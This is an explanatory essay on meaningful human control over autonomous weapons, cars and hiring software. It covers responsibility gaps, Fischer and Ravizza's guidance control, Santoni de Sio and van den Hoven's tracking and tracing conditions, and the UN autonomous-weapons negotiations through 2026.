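# Meaningful Human Control: Whose Reasons an Autonomous System Must Follow, and How Much Control Makes a Person Responsible

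## What is meaningful human control, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that can make a person responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system here means a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one, such as a weapon that picks its own targets, a car that steers itself or software that ranks job applicants. The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued since about what it requires. The concept was meant to address the worry that a machine acting by itself may do serious harm for which nobody is responsible.

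In May 2016 a driver died in Florida when a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's system for automatic steering and speed control, drove into the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) mention the crash, in which the software mistook a large white truck for part of the sky, at the start of *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, now the leading philosophical account of the subject. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, and added that Autopilot's design had let the driver stop attending to the road for long periods. It is hard to blame any of the people involved. The truck driver made a common mistake, which an alert motorist might have survived. The motorist relied too much on a system whose design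 encouraged reliance. Tesla had told its customers to stay attentive, and none of its engineers decided that a car should drive into a truck at speed.

### The responsibility gap

Ordinarily, it is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Aristotle likewise excused people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance. A motorist whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, while a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a vial that someone else mislabelled controls the syringe but lacks the knowledge. In such cases another person, perhaps the mechanic or the pharmacist, often meets both conditions. A responsibility gap arises when a system causes a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one meets both conditions.

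The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias observed that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible if it fails to work as specified, and that otherwise the operator is responsible for how it is used. Machines that learn make this division progressively less clear. A programmer who writes explicit rules can read them and correct a faulty one, but a trained neural network's behaviour depends on a mass of numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read as rules. A machine that keeps learning in use, by trial and error, will make errors as part of its normal operation, so a harmful act need not indicate a defect. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, and that neither has enough control over it to be responsible. Society must then either give up such machines,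 which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover every case.

Much depends on how strictly one reads "predict". Someone who could not have foreseen a particular act may still have foreseen that acts of that kind would occur, and partly for this reason, some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. But when the stakes are high, a general expectation that something will go wrong is a weak basis for blame. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised the problem for autonomous weapons, where the stakes are highest.

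Sparrow starts from a premise about just war: it is permissible to fight only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths. Suppose, then, that an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a human pilot done this, there would be a war criminal to try. Sparrow goes through the candidates:

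- **The programmers.** If they were negligent, they are to blame. But if they disclosed that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever chose to use it accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Blaming them for those choices would resemble blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** Armies might prefer this answer, since an officer who orders long-range shelling already accepts that shells go astray. Yet an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong people has chosen them. The officer's orders influence its choice without determining it, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.
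- **The machine.** To hold an agent responsible is to treat it as a fit object of praise and blame, reward and punishment. Punishment has to be something the agent can suffer, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine what it would be for a machine to suffer in the right way.

Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war, because no one is left to hold responsible. He compares them to child soldiers, who have enough will of their own to escape an adult's control but are too immature to be held responsible themselves.

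Sparrow's argument by elimination is weakest where it rules out the commander. An officer who cannot tell whom the weapon will attack still chose to release it, and Sparrow needs a further argument to show that knowingly taking that risk leaves the officer blameless. His reasoning also applies only to weapons independent enough to break the link between an order and its result. This suggests that militaries could keep weapons with some autonomy if the link stayed strong enough for the officer to remain responsible. The term "meaningful human control" was meant to describe a link that strong.

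### What sort of responsibility is missing

Sparrow's argument concerns blame and punishment, but responsibility can mean other things too. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) separates three senses of the word. Accountability means being open to blame or sanction, as when a drunk driver injures a cyclist. Answerability means owing an explanation. A surgeon whose patient dies must be able to tell the family why this operation seemed the right one, even if the surgeon did nothing wrong. Attributability means that an act expresses a person's own values. Someone who laughs when a stranger falls over shows their own callousness, even if nobody reproaches them for it.

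A system may leave a gap in one sense of responsibility but not in another. After the Florida crash, Tesla could owe the public an explanation of how its software interpreted the road, even if no single engineer deserved punishment. It is also hard to say whose values a failure to recognise a truck expresses.

The law makes a related distinction between liability to pay compensation and criminal responsibility. Some forms of liability, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, require only fairly simple causal control over events, so a legislature can make a manufacturer pay for an accident that nobody foresaw. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Without those conditions, a conviction would be unfair and hard for prosecutors to obtain, however strong the political will. The responsibility gap that troubled Sparrow can therefore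 remain even when victims are compensated.

### From weapons to cars, medicine and hiring

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations discussions. The principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them.

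Meaningful human control drew support partly because people with different objections to autonomous weapons could all ask for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three objections that were already being raised. Some critics doubted that robots could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Others, including the Holy See, thought it wrong for a machine to control a human being's life and death, however good the technology. The third objection was the responsibility gap. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and an open letter whose signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about a thousand researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The United States, however, has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu.

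The American complaint has some force, since nobody had said in any detail what the phrase meant. Supporters of the phrase have been clearer about its purpose. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, repeats the original claim that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control.

The same reasoning applies to machines that aren't weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended their account to self-driving cars, and Liu and Xu apply the idea to medical diagnosis and to software that assists courts. In their medical example, a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. If the algorithm can overrule the correction, the doctor has authority in name only. *Meaningful human control* (2023), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, uses automated vehicles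 and hiring as its two main cases. Civilian uses change what is at stake. A rejected job applicant seldom wants anyone punished. The applicant lacks a person who can explain the rejection and reverse it if the reason was bad, so the problem is more one of answerability than of blame.

### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Putting a person in the loop, so that the system can do nothing consequential until a human approves, does not guarantee meaningful control. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a case that shows why, in which an operator's whole job at a console is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator is awake and present, and the weapon cannot fire unless the button is pushed. But the operator knows only that the light is on, not what the sensors detected, what else might have produced the same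 signal or who is standing near the target, and so never has a basis for holding back.

Santoni de Sio and vanden Hoven find two faults in such an arrangement. A person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the morally more important parts, in this case whatever makes the light go on. The person may also have too little information or too few options to seriously influence the outcome. Responsibility ordinarily requires control and knowledge, and the button gives the operator little control and almost no knowledge. If the light goes on for a school bus, the operator is a poor candidate for blame, even though blaming them would be very convenient. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to absorb the impact of a crash.

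A better console would help only up to a point. A person can contribute to an outcome intentionally, with plenty of data on the screen, but still be unable to respond properly under the circumstances or misjudge what the system can do. The driver in Florida had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a view of the road. A recruiter who must approve a program's ranking of four hundred applicants before lunch has the formal power to reject any of the rankings, but will probably reject very few.

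Weapons negotiators know that a token human role could be used to claim that a weapon is not autonomous. A United Nations draft from July 2024 counted weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the passage as a guard against bad-faith readings. It is less clear whether a person must be in the loop at all. Some legal scholars and ethicists insist that a human operator decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others think careful planning under existing military targeting procedures can preserve control without this.

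### The wording before the United Nations

Governments have not settled the matter either. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted elements for a possible instrument. These cover systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. The group's earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's summary of the agreed elements, in the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses "control and human judgment". It omits "meaningful", and in its word order "human" no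 longer clearly applies to "control", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach it to both words. Türkiye said, in a United Nations transcript of the final negotiations, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia opposed, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

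Even a binding text would need to define control precisely enough for engineers to design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that a system must track the relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. This leaves open whose reasons are relevant when the passenger in a self-driving car, its manufacturer, the pedestrian ahead and the legislature may all want something different from the car. It also leaves open how much control and understanding a person must have before it is fair to hold them responsible for what the machine does.

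## How can a person be in control of what a machine does by itself?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based both of their conditions on a theory about human action, not machines. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people need over their own acts to be morally responsible for them. Suppose a learner driver steers a car to the right while an instructor with a second steering wheel is ready to force it right if she tries anything else. She can't make the car go any other way, so she lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control over its direction. But she does steer it, for her own reasons and by her own skill. They call this guidance control and argue that responsibility requires no more control than this.

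Someone who hands a task to a machine often cannot change the outcome when it occurs, so a theory that requires only guidance control is a promising place to start. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory because it concerns how the process that leads to an act works, and such a process might include a machine. Some other philosophers tie responsibility to a special human power to act independently of earlier causes. A machine has no such power, so on that view it may seem that no one is responsible once a machine makes the decision.

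### Guidance control

In Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a person has guidance control of an action when the action comes from a mechanism that is moderately reasons-responsive and is the person's own. A "mechanism" is whatever process produces the action, such as careful deliberation or unthinking habit.

Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on them. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains receptivity with the example of someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. The process behind the purchase is tested for receptivity by keeping it fixed, changing the price, and asking whether the buyer would have recognised, say, $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. Recognising one such reason is not enough, because a buyer who would see $5 million as too much but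 see nothing wrong with $6 million does not understand prices. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the cases in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral.

Fischer and Ravizza set a much weaker requirement for reactivity, which is that in at least one possible situation where the same process operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to one reason can react to any. "Moderate" responsiveness combines regular receptivity with this weak reactivity, as a compromise between thresholds that would excuse nearly everyone and thresholds that would excuse hardly anyone.

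The theory has to distinguish people who act badly from people who are not in control. Suppose a person with agoraphobia sees from the window that someone in the street needs help and agrees that they ought to go out, but stays inside because the fear is too strong. This person can recognize the reason to help (receptivity) but cannot act on it (reactivity). Powerful drugs, a brain lesion or direct manipulation of the brain may bypass a person's response to reasons altogether.

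Less extreme phobias are harder to classify. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Fred, who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. Since there is one situation in which Fred would react to a reason for leaving, his mechanism passes the test. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but would not blame him for it. They use "responsible" to mean that a person is a candidate for praise or blame, whether or not anyone should actually blame them. This saves the definition but makes "responsible" a rather weak term. If the definition carries over to machines, proof that an operator had guidance control over a weapon would make the operator a candidate for blame but would not settle whether anyone should blame them.

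### Making a mechanism one's own

A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well. The trouble is that someone else installed the values on which they act. Fischer and Ravizza exclude such cases by requiring that the mechanism be the person's own, and a person makes it their own by "taking responsibility" for it. This has three parts:

- The person sees that their choices have effects in the world.
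- The person sees that others may fairly react to them, with resentment or gratitude for example, because of those effects.
- The person bases both of these views on the evidence in an appropriate way.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes taking responsibility as a gradual part of moral education. Children learn that their actions make a difference and that other people hold them to account for what they do. They take responsibility for a kind of process, such as their own deliberation, and don't have to do so again for each act. The requirement that these beliefs be based on evidence is meant to exclude people whose manipulators have implanted the right beliefs along with everything else.

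Not everyone accepts that a person's history matters in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Harry Frankfurt held that someone given a whole new character by a manipulator is still responsible for what that character leads to, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. But history matters in at least one kind of case. Two drivers are equally unfit to drive, one because he chose to get drunk and the other because somebody drugged his tea. Neither has guidance control when he hits a cyclist, yet we blame only the first, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, which he controlled and made knowing how drinking affects driving.

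People can also take responsibility for a process that runs partly outside their heads. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, must expect others to hold them accountable for it.

### The tracking condition

Fischer and Ravizza were concerned mainly with processes inside a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, drawing on a view in the philosophy of mind that thinking and deciding can extend into a person's tools and surroundings. An officer's order, the targeting software and the operator's display would then belong to one process that ends in a strike. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses how broad a "system" becomes on this view. For a self-driving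 car, it includes the vehicle, the people operating it, the traffic around it and the legal and political arrangements that govern the roads.

The tracking condition applies the requirement of reasons-responsiveness to this larger process. To be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the result. These reasons may be those of designers or legislators as well as operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define responding more exactly.

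Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can fall short of knowledge. For example, a tennis fan might see Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Rafael Nadal, switch off the television and conclude that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same two men. When play resumes, Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but the fan doesn't know that Federer won, because the fan would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

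Nozick's remedy is to require that the belief follow the facts in situations that did not arise. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and let M be the method an officer uses to find out. Then M tracks P if both of these hold:

- If children were not present, M would not indicate that they were. In symbols: ¬P □→ ¬M(P).
- If children were present, M would indicate that they were. In symbols: P □→ M(P).

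Here ¬ means "not", M(P) means that the method gives P as its result, and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". A sensor that always signals that children are present satisfies the conditional about their presence but fails the one about their absence, while a sensor that never signals does the reverse. Probabilistic software can also qualify if it is reliable enough for the purpose.

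A system under meaningful human control has to track reasons as well as facts. This can be expressed with the same pair of conditionals: if there were sufficient reason for a car to brake, it would brake, and if there were not, it would drive on. A system can track facts without tracking reasons, or reasons without facts. A weapon might detect children perfectly and fire anyway, or it might follow its commander's instruction to spare children exactly while its camera mistakes them for adults.

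### Why good results are not enough

A system can produce excellent results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell an example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program learned to detect snow.

Some invented figures show how a test can miss this. Suppose the program labels every animal in snow a wolf and every animal on grass a husky. Its makers test it on 200 photographs like the ones it was trained on. Later someone else tests it on 200 photographs in which wolves and huskies each appear as often in snow as on grass.

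| Photograph | First test | Second test | Program's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 100 | 50 | Wolf (right) |
| Wolf on grass | 0 | 50 | Husky (wrong) |
| Husky in snow | 0 | 50 | Wolf (wrong) |
| Husky on grass | 100 | 50 | Husky (right) |
| **Correct labels** | **200 of 200** | **100 of 200** | |

The same program gets everything right in the first test and does no better than chance in the second. A program that recognised wolves would also have scored 200 in the first test, so the makers could not tell from that score which kind they had built. Nozick's conditionals both fail for a single photograph of a wolf in snow, although the program labels it correctly. If a husky had been standing in the same snow, the program would still have labelled it a wolf, and if the wolf had been standing on grass, the program would have labelled it a husky.

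In weapons, the equivalent of the snow might be the model of a missile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a naval defence system that treats an incoming enemy missile as friendly because allies use the same type. The commander's reason is to stop enemy missiles, but the system responds to a feature that usually goes with being friendly. It will serve the commander well only as long as enemies and allies use different types of missile.

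Engineers can repair a failure of tracking by improving the machine or by changing what it encounters. On this account, a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road gives it a separate lane where it never meets them. The lane would meet the demand that responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable, because someone built it for this purpose and can check that it is still closed to pedestrians. The snow-detecting program would also do well in a valley where no husky ever stood in snow, but this would not meet the demand, because nobody arranged the match between wolves and snow and nobody would notice when it ended.

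Blind spots are a harder problem, which Fischer and Ravizza's theory faced before anyone applied it to machines. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours. His receptivity to reasons is still regular, because regularity does not require perfection, and he can react to the reasons he recognises. By Fischer and Ravizza's definition, he therefore had guidance control when he slapped you. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that a pattern of recognition with this gap is not understandable, but then Tony would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he can recognise. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that a responsible person must at least be able to recognise the reason that is actually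 present.

Tony's behaviour is strange in a person but would be ordinary in a machine. A car might detect adults, children and cyclists almost without fail but miss a person in a wheelchair with a blanket over the wheels, and its record could still be superb. The claim that reactivity is all of a piece also looks much less plausible for a machine, since a car that can brake for a lorry may be unable to swerve for anything. Nozick's conditionals help here because they concern circumstances close to the actual ones. The person in the wheelchair is there and the car does not respond, so tracking fails in this case whatever happened in the others. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a system need track reasons only on "a sufficient number of occasions", and the car could meet that condition if such cases were rare enough.

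The comparison with Tony fails in one respect. Although Tony's blind spot excuses him, an engineer who could have put a wheelchair on the test track is not excused by the car's blind spot.

### The tracing condition

Whether the engineer is responsible depends on what the engineer understood, and this is the subject of the tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one who:

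- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person must meet both parts of the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022) restates it and adds that this person must have the mental and physical capacities their role requires.

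The condition is named for cases like the drunk driver's, but its content comes from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of taking responsibility. The drunk driver's responsibility traces back through one person's life, while responsibility for what an autonomous system does may have to be traced through several people and several machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system that takes over in emergencies that leave only a split second to act. The pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check and later finds that the system has locked them out may be responsible for the collision, even though they could no longer prevent it. But no pilot can inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of those people failed,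 responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

This can demand a great deal of one person. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and range, whether it can comply with the law in a particular battle, whether someone could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A regulation can require generals to assess all this, but they may not be able to. A legal duty also doesn't ensure that they will feel responsible, since people who rely on computers for their decisions may come to feel that the decisions are no longer theirs.

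For the same reason, choosing someone to blame is not enough. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver on board. Kozlovski notes that just naming the driver, or a software engineer, as responsible would not have satisfied the tracing condition. The person would need the right training for the role, and the system would have to make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility.

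### The two commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test their conditions on two military cases. In one, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. They judge that both conditions hold, because she understands the weapon and her own responsibility, and the system responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The attack is a deliberate crime for which she is clearly culpable. Meaningful human control therefore ensures that someone can be held responsible for what a system does, but more is needed to prevent atrocities and make the system do good.

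Such a crude weapon can track the commander's reasons only in combination with the commander herself. Once in the air, it would kill civilians whether or not she cared about them. But she knew this, so if she had cared, she would not have launched it. Her knowledge is essential to this result. A commander who wrongly believed that the weapon spared civilians would have launched it even if she cared about them a great deal. Tracking and tracing are thus less independent than they appear, because a system with a crude machine depends on someone's understanding to stay responsive to reasons.

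In the other case nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know exactly how limited the weapon is, but they do not feel responsible for how it is used, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training or experience with it. The understanding that the tracing condition requires is spread across the organisation, and no individual has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is a responsibility gap.

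Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to assign blame for it, so it is not enough that the two groups together had the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility. The programmers could foresee the accident but saw no reason to act, and the commanders, who would have acted, did not foresee it. A short conversation between the two groups might have prevented the accident.

The verdict also depends on the phrase "in a position to understand," since a person can satisfy the tracing condition merely by being in that position. The programmers were surely in a position to understand that the families of the dead might blame them, and commanders with access to the test results were in a position to learn the weapon's limits. If a chance to find out is enough, someone probably met both parts of the condition and there was no gap. But requiring actual understanding would let people escape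 responsibility by not asking questions. A reasonable middle course is to require what a person in that role could be expected to find out, given their time and training. On this reading, the commanders fail the condition only if nobody gave them a real chance to learn, and then we should ask who sent them into the field unprepared.

Fischer and Ravizza are more lenient towards people who do not see themselves as responsible. Mele gave them the case of Phil, who becomes convinced that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil is then not a proper target for resentment or blame, because he no longer sees his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. This is hard to believe even of Phil, and organisations could abuse it. A company could teach its operators that the computer makes all the decisions, and those who believed it could not properly be blamed.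 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by counting people who are in a position to understand their responsibility, though this departs from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which they started with.

### Can a shared mechanism be anyone's own?

The coin toss is the best evidence that a person can own a process that includes a device, but everyone understands a coin. It has two outcomes, it will behave tomorrow as it did today, and the person who tosses it chose to toss it. A system that learns may have changed since the operator was trained on it, and many people helped make it. People come to own their deliberation by growing up with it and seeing, over years, how others respond to what they do, and nobody has that kind of history with new software.

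Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace ownership with a weaker requirement, that at least one person has the right understanding. A safety engineer might know every flaw in a car's software, know that the public will blame her if the car kills someone, and beg her employer not to release it. If the employer releases it anyway, she meets both parts of the tracing condition as written, but she does not meaningfully control the car. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a sailor in much the same position. His rudder has broken through no fault of his own, and he knows where the boat is heading but cannot steer it. Elsewhere in their paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "understanding and endorsing", which would exclude the engineer, as would Kozlovski's requirement that the responsible person be able to act. Some such addition seems necessary, because the condition would otherwise identify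 whoever is best informed, even if that person tried to prevent the accident.

The number of people who contribute to a mechanism is less of an obstacle. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity that they must divide, so the same mechanism can belong to more than one of them. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act without being the only one to blame. If this is true when the intermediary is a free human being, it is hard to see why using a machine instead should make responsibility impossible. A commander who sends out a weapon to kill prisoners is as responsible as one who orders a soldier to do it.

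However, Blomberg's argument covers people who intend the result, and nobody intends most accidents with autonomous systems. The programmers and commanders in the second military case each contributed to a process that none of them understood as a whole. Calling the mechanism "theirs" would imply that a group can own what none of its members owns. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say this, and they insist on an individual owner. So the extension works for a person who knows what the device will do, chooses to rely on it and could have refused, however many others helped to build it, but it does not put a group of partly informed contributors in control.

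### How far back can responsibility be traced?

When nobody is in control at the moment of the accident, the account depends on finding someone who was in control earlier. To trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, we need a time when the person had control and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. Drunk driving fits this pattern because everyone knows what alcohol does. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas argued that there is often no such time, and described people who seem responsible for what they do even so. If he is right, philosophers must give up tracing, revise their view of how much a responsible person must know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

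His best-known case is Jeff the Jerk. At fifteen, Jeff notices that rude boys are popular with girls and sets out to become like them. He succeeds so well that by middle age he is insensitive to other people's feelings. When his company tells him to lay off a group of long-serving employees, he does it cruelly. Jeff seems blameworthy. But if he can no longer help being like this, his responsibility must come from the choice he made at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen the layoffs.

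Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on how we describe it. A fifteen-year-old cannot foresee that he will dismiss these employees on this day in this manner, or even that he will ever dismiss anybody. But he can foresee that if he becomes a jerk he will treat some people badly, and they think this is enough. (They also doubt that Jeff has lost the ability to behave better.) Another of Vargas's characters, Paulina, takes her small son to a park in Florida and freezes in terror when an alligator approaches him. Fischer and Tognazzini think she is probably not responsible for failing to save him. If she is, it is because she should have found out about the local wildlife before the trip. This resembles the pilot's duty to check the cockpit. When someone should have inquired, their ignorance does not necessarily prevent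 us from tracing their responsibility back to an earlier choice.

The reply about Jeff is persuasive, but applied to machines it could make manufacturers responsible for any crash. All car manufacturers can foresee that some of their cars will be involved in fatal accidents. If that general expectation were enough, the requirement of foresight would exclude nothing. Responsibility should trace back to someone only if that person could have foreseen a kind of failure specific enough to do something about, such as the software confusing a pale vehicle with a bright sky.

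Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, points out that Jeff made a decision, which helped Fischer and Tognazzini's argument. Shabo's character, Greg the Greedy, never makes one. At a new school, Greg nervously copies the manners of the popular children, and over the years he gets into the habit of dividing people into important people and nobodies. By adulthood he has become incapable of taking the interests of his social inferiors into account, so he recommends far more job cuts than his superiors expect, in the hope of a slightly larger bonus. Shabo examines twelve points in Greg's life, from his first sneer to his first job, and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen what he would become. Shabo suggests a compromise but leaves open whether it will work. Tracing would require foresight in cases like drunk driving, but people could be blameworthy for the accumulated effects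 of their free choices on their own character even if they could never have foreseen those effects.

Other philosophers think the problem can be reduced or avoided. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues that tracing is much less troublesome once we look closely at what responsible people must know. Matt King thinks we can do without tracing, as Flummer explains in *In Defense of Tracing*, because the drunk driver's recklessness or negligence accounts for all of his responsibility. Applied to machines, King's proposal would direct blame at the decision to release a badly tested system, so two companies that took the same risk would be equally to blame even if only one of them killed somebody. This view is defensible, but it leaves the main difficulty in place, since to call the release negligent we must still show that someone could have known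 better at the time.

Greg is the most worrying of these characters for anyone who builds software that keeps changing. A company might update its program for ranking job applicants every week for three years. Each update is small and passes its tests, but by the end the program marks down anyone who has taken time off to care for a relative, and at no point should an engineer have seen this coming. Shabo's compromise would not help much here. Greg is one person, and arguably he should answer for what he has made of himself, but the program's engineers have come and gone, and perhaps none of them was there for more than a year of the drift. Unlike Greg or the drunk driver, though, the company can stop at any point, test the program as it now is, and make sure that someone who understands the results has the authority to withdraw it.

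## Whose reasons should the system follow?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this question open. Their tracking condition requires a system to follow relevant human reasons, but it does not specify whose. A weapon that follows its programmers' or legislators' reasons can therefore meet the condition while sometimes disregarding the soldier who operates it. They admit that the word "relevant" has moral content, because deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system ought to serve. People can thus accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it. The answer also depends on the setting. They expect a robot in healthcare to respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

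### The candidates

Consider a driverless taxi carrying a passenger across a city. At least six groups of people have some claim to influence how it drives:

- The passenger is the user, and the trip is for their benefit. Only they know where they want to go, or that they feel ill and need to stop.
- The taxi company deploys the cars. Its managers choose where and when the cars run, can see patterns across thousands of trips, and can take the whole fleet off the road.
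- The designers settle much of the car's behaviour before any passenger gets in, and they usually understand it best. As Liu and Xu note, they may also have to answer for what it does if its operator is not at fault, which gives them a fair claim to influence it.
- Legislators, at least in a democracy, can claim to act for everyone, and common rules let road users predict one another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to comply with all the traffic rules, though possibly not with an individual driver's eccentric reading of them.
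- Society at large has conventions that no legislature has written down, such as letting another car in where two lanes merge. The car should sometimes follow these too, although they differ from place to place.
- Pedestrians, cyclists and residents share the risk without getting the ride, and probably nobody asked them whether they wanted driverless taxis in their street.

Kwik's 2022 framework for autonomous weapons shortens the list to the operator. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises this and finds it striking that the framework includes no other human agents, since many people further from the weapon also influence what it does. But if all of them count, engineers need to know what to do when their reasons conflict.

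### The proximity scale

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) proposed a proximity scale, which orders human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home safely is a more distal one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that designers would choose among reasons arbitrarily if it stayed vague which reasons were "relevant".

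Part of the idea comes from John Michon, who in 1985 divided a driver's task into three levels. Strategic control means planning the journey, tactical control means manoeuvring, and operational control means steering and braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model sets too low a standard for deciding who controls an automated car. A person could count as in control because the car was heading for their chosen destination, even if they had no idea how it was getting there. The model also applies equally well to software and people, although only people can be responsible.

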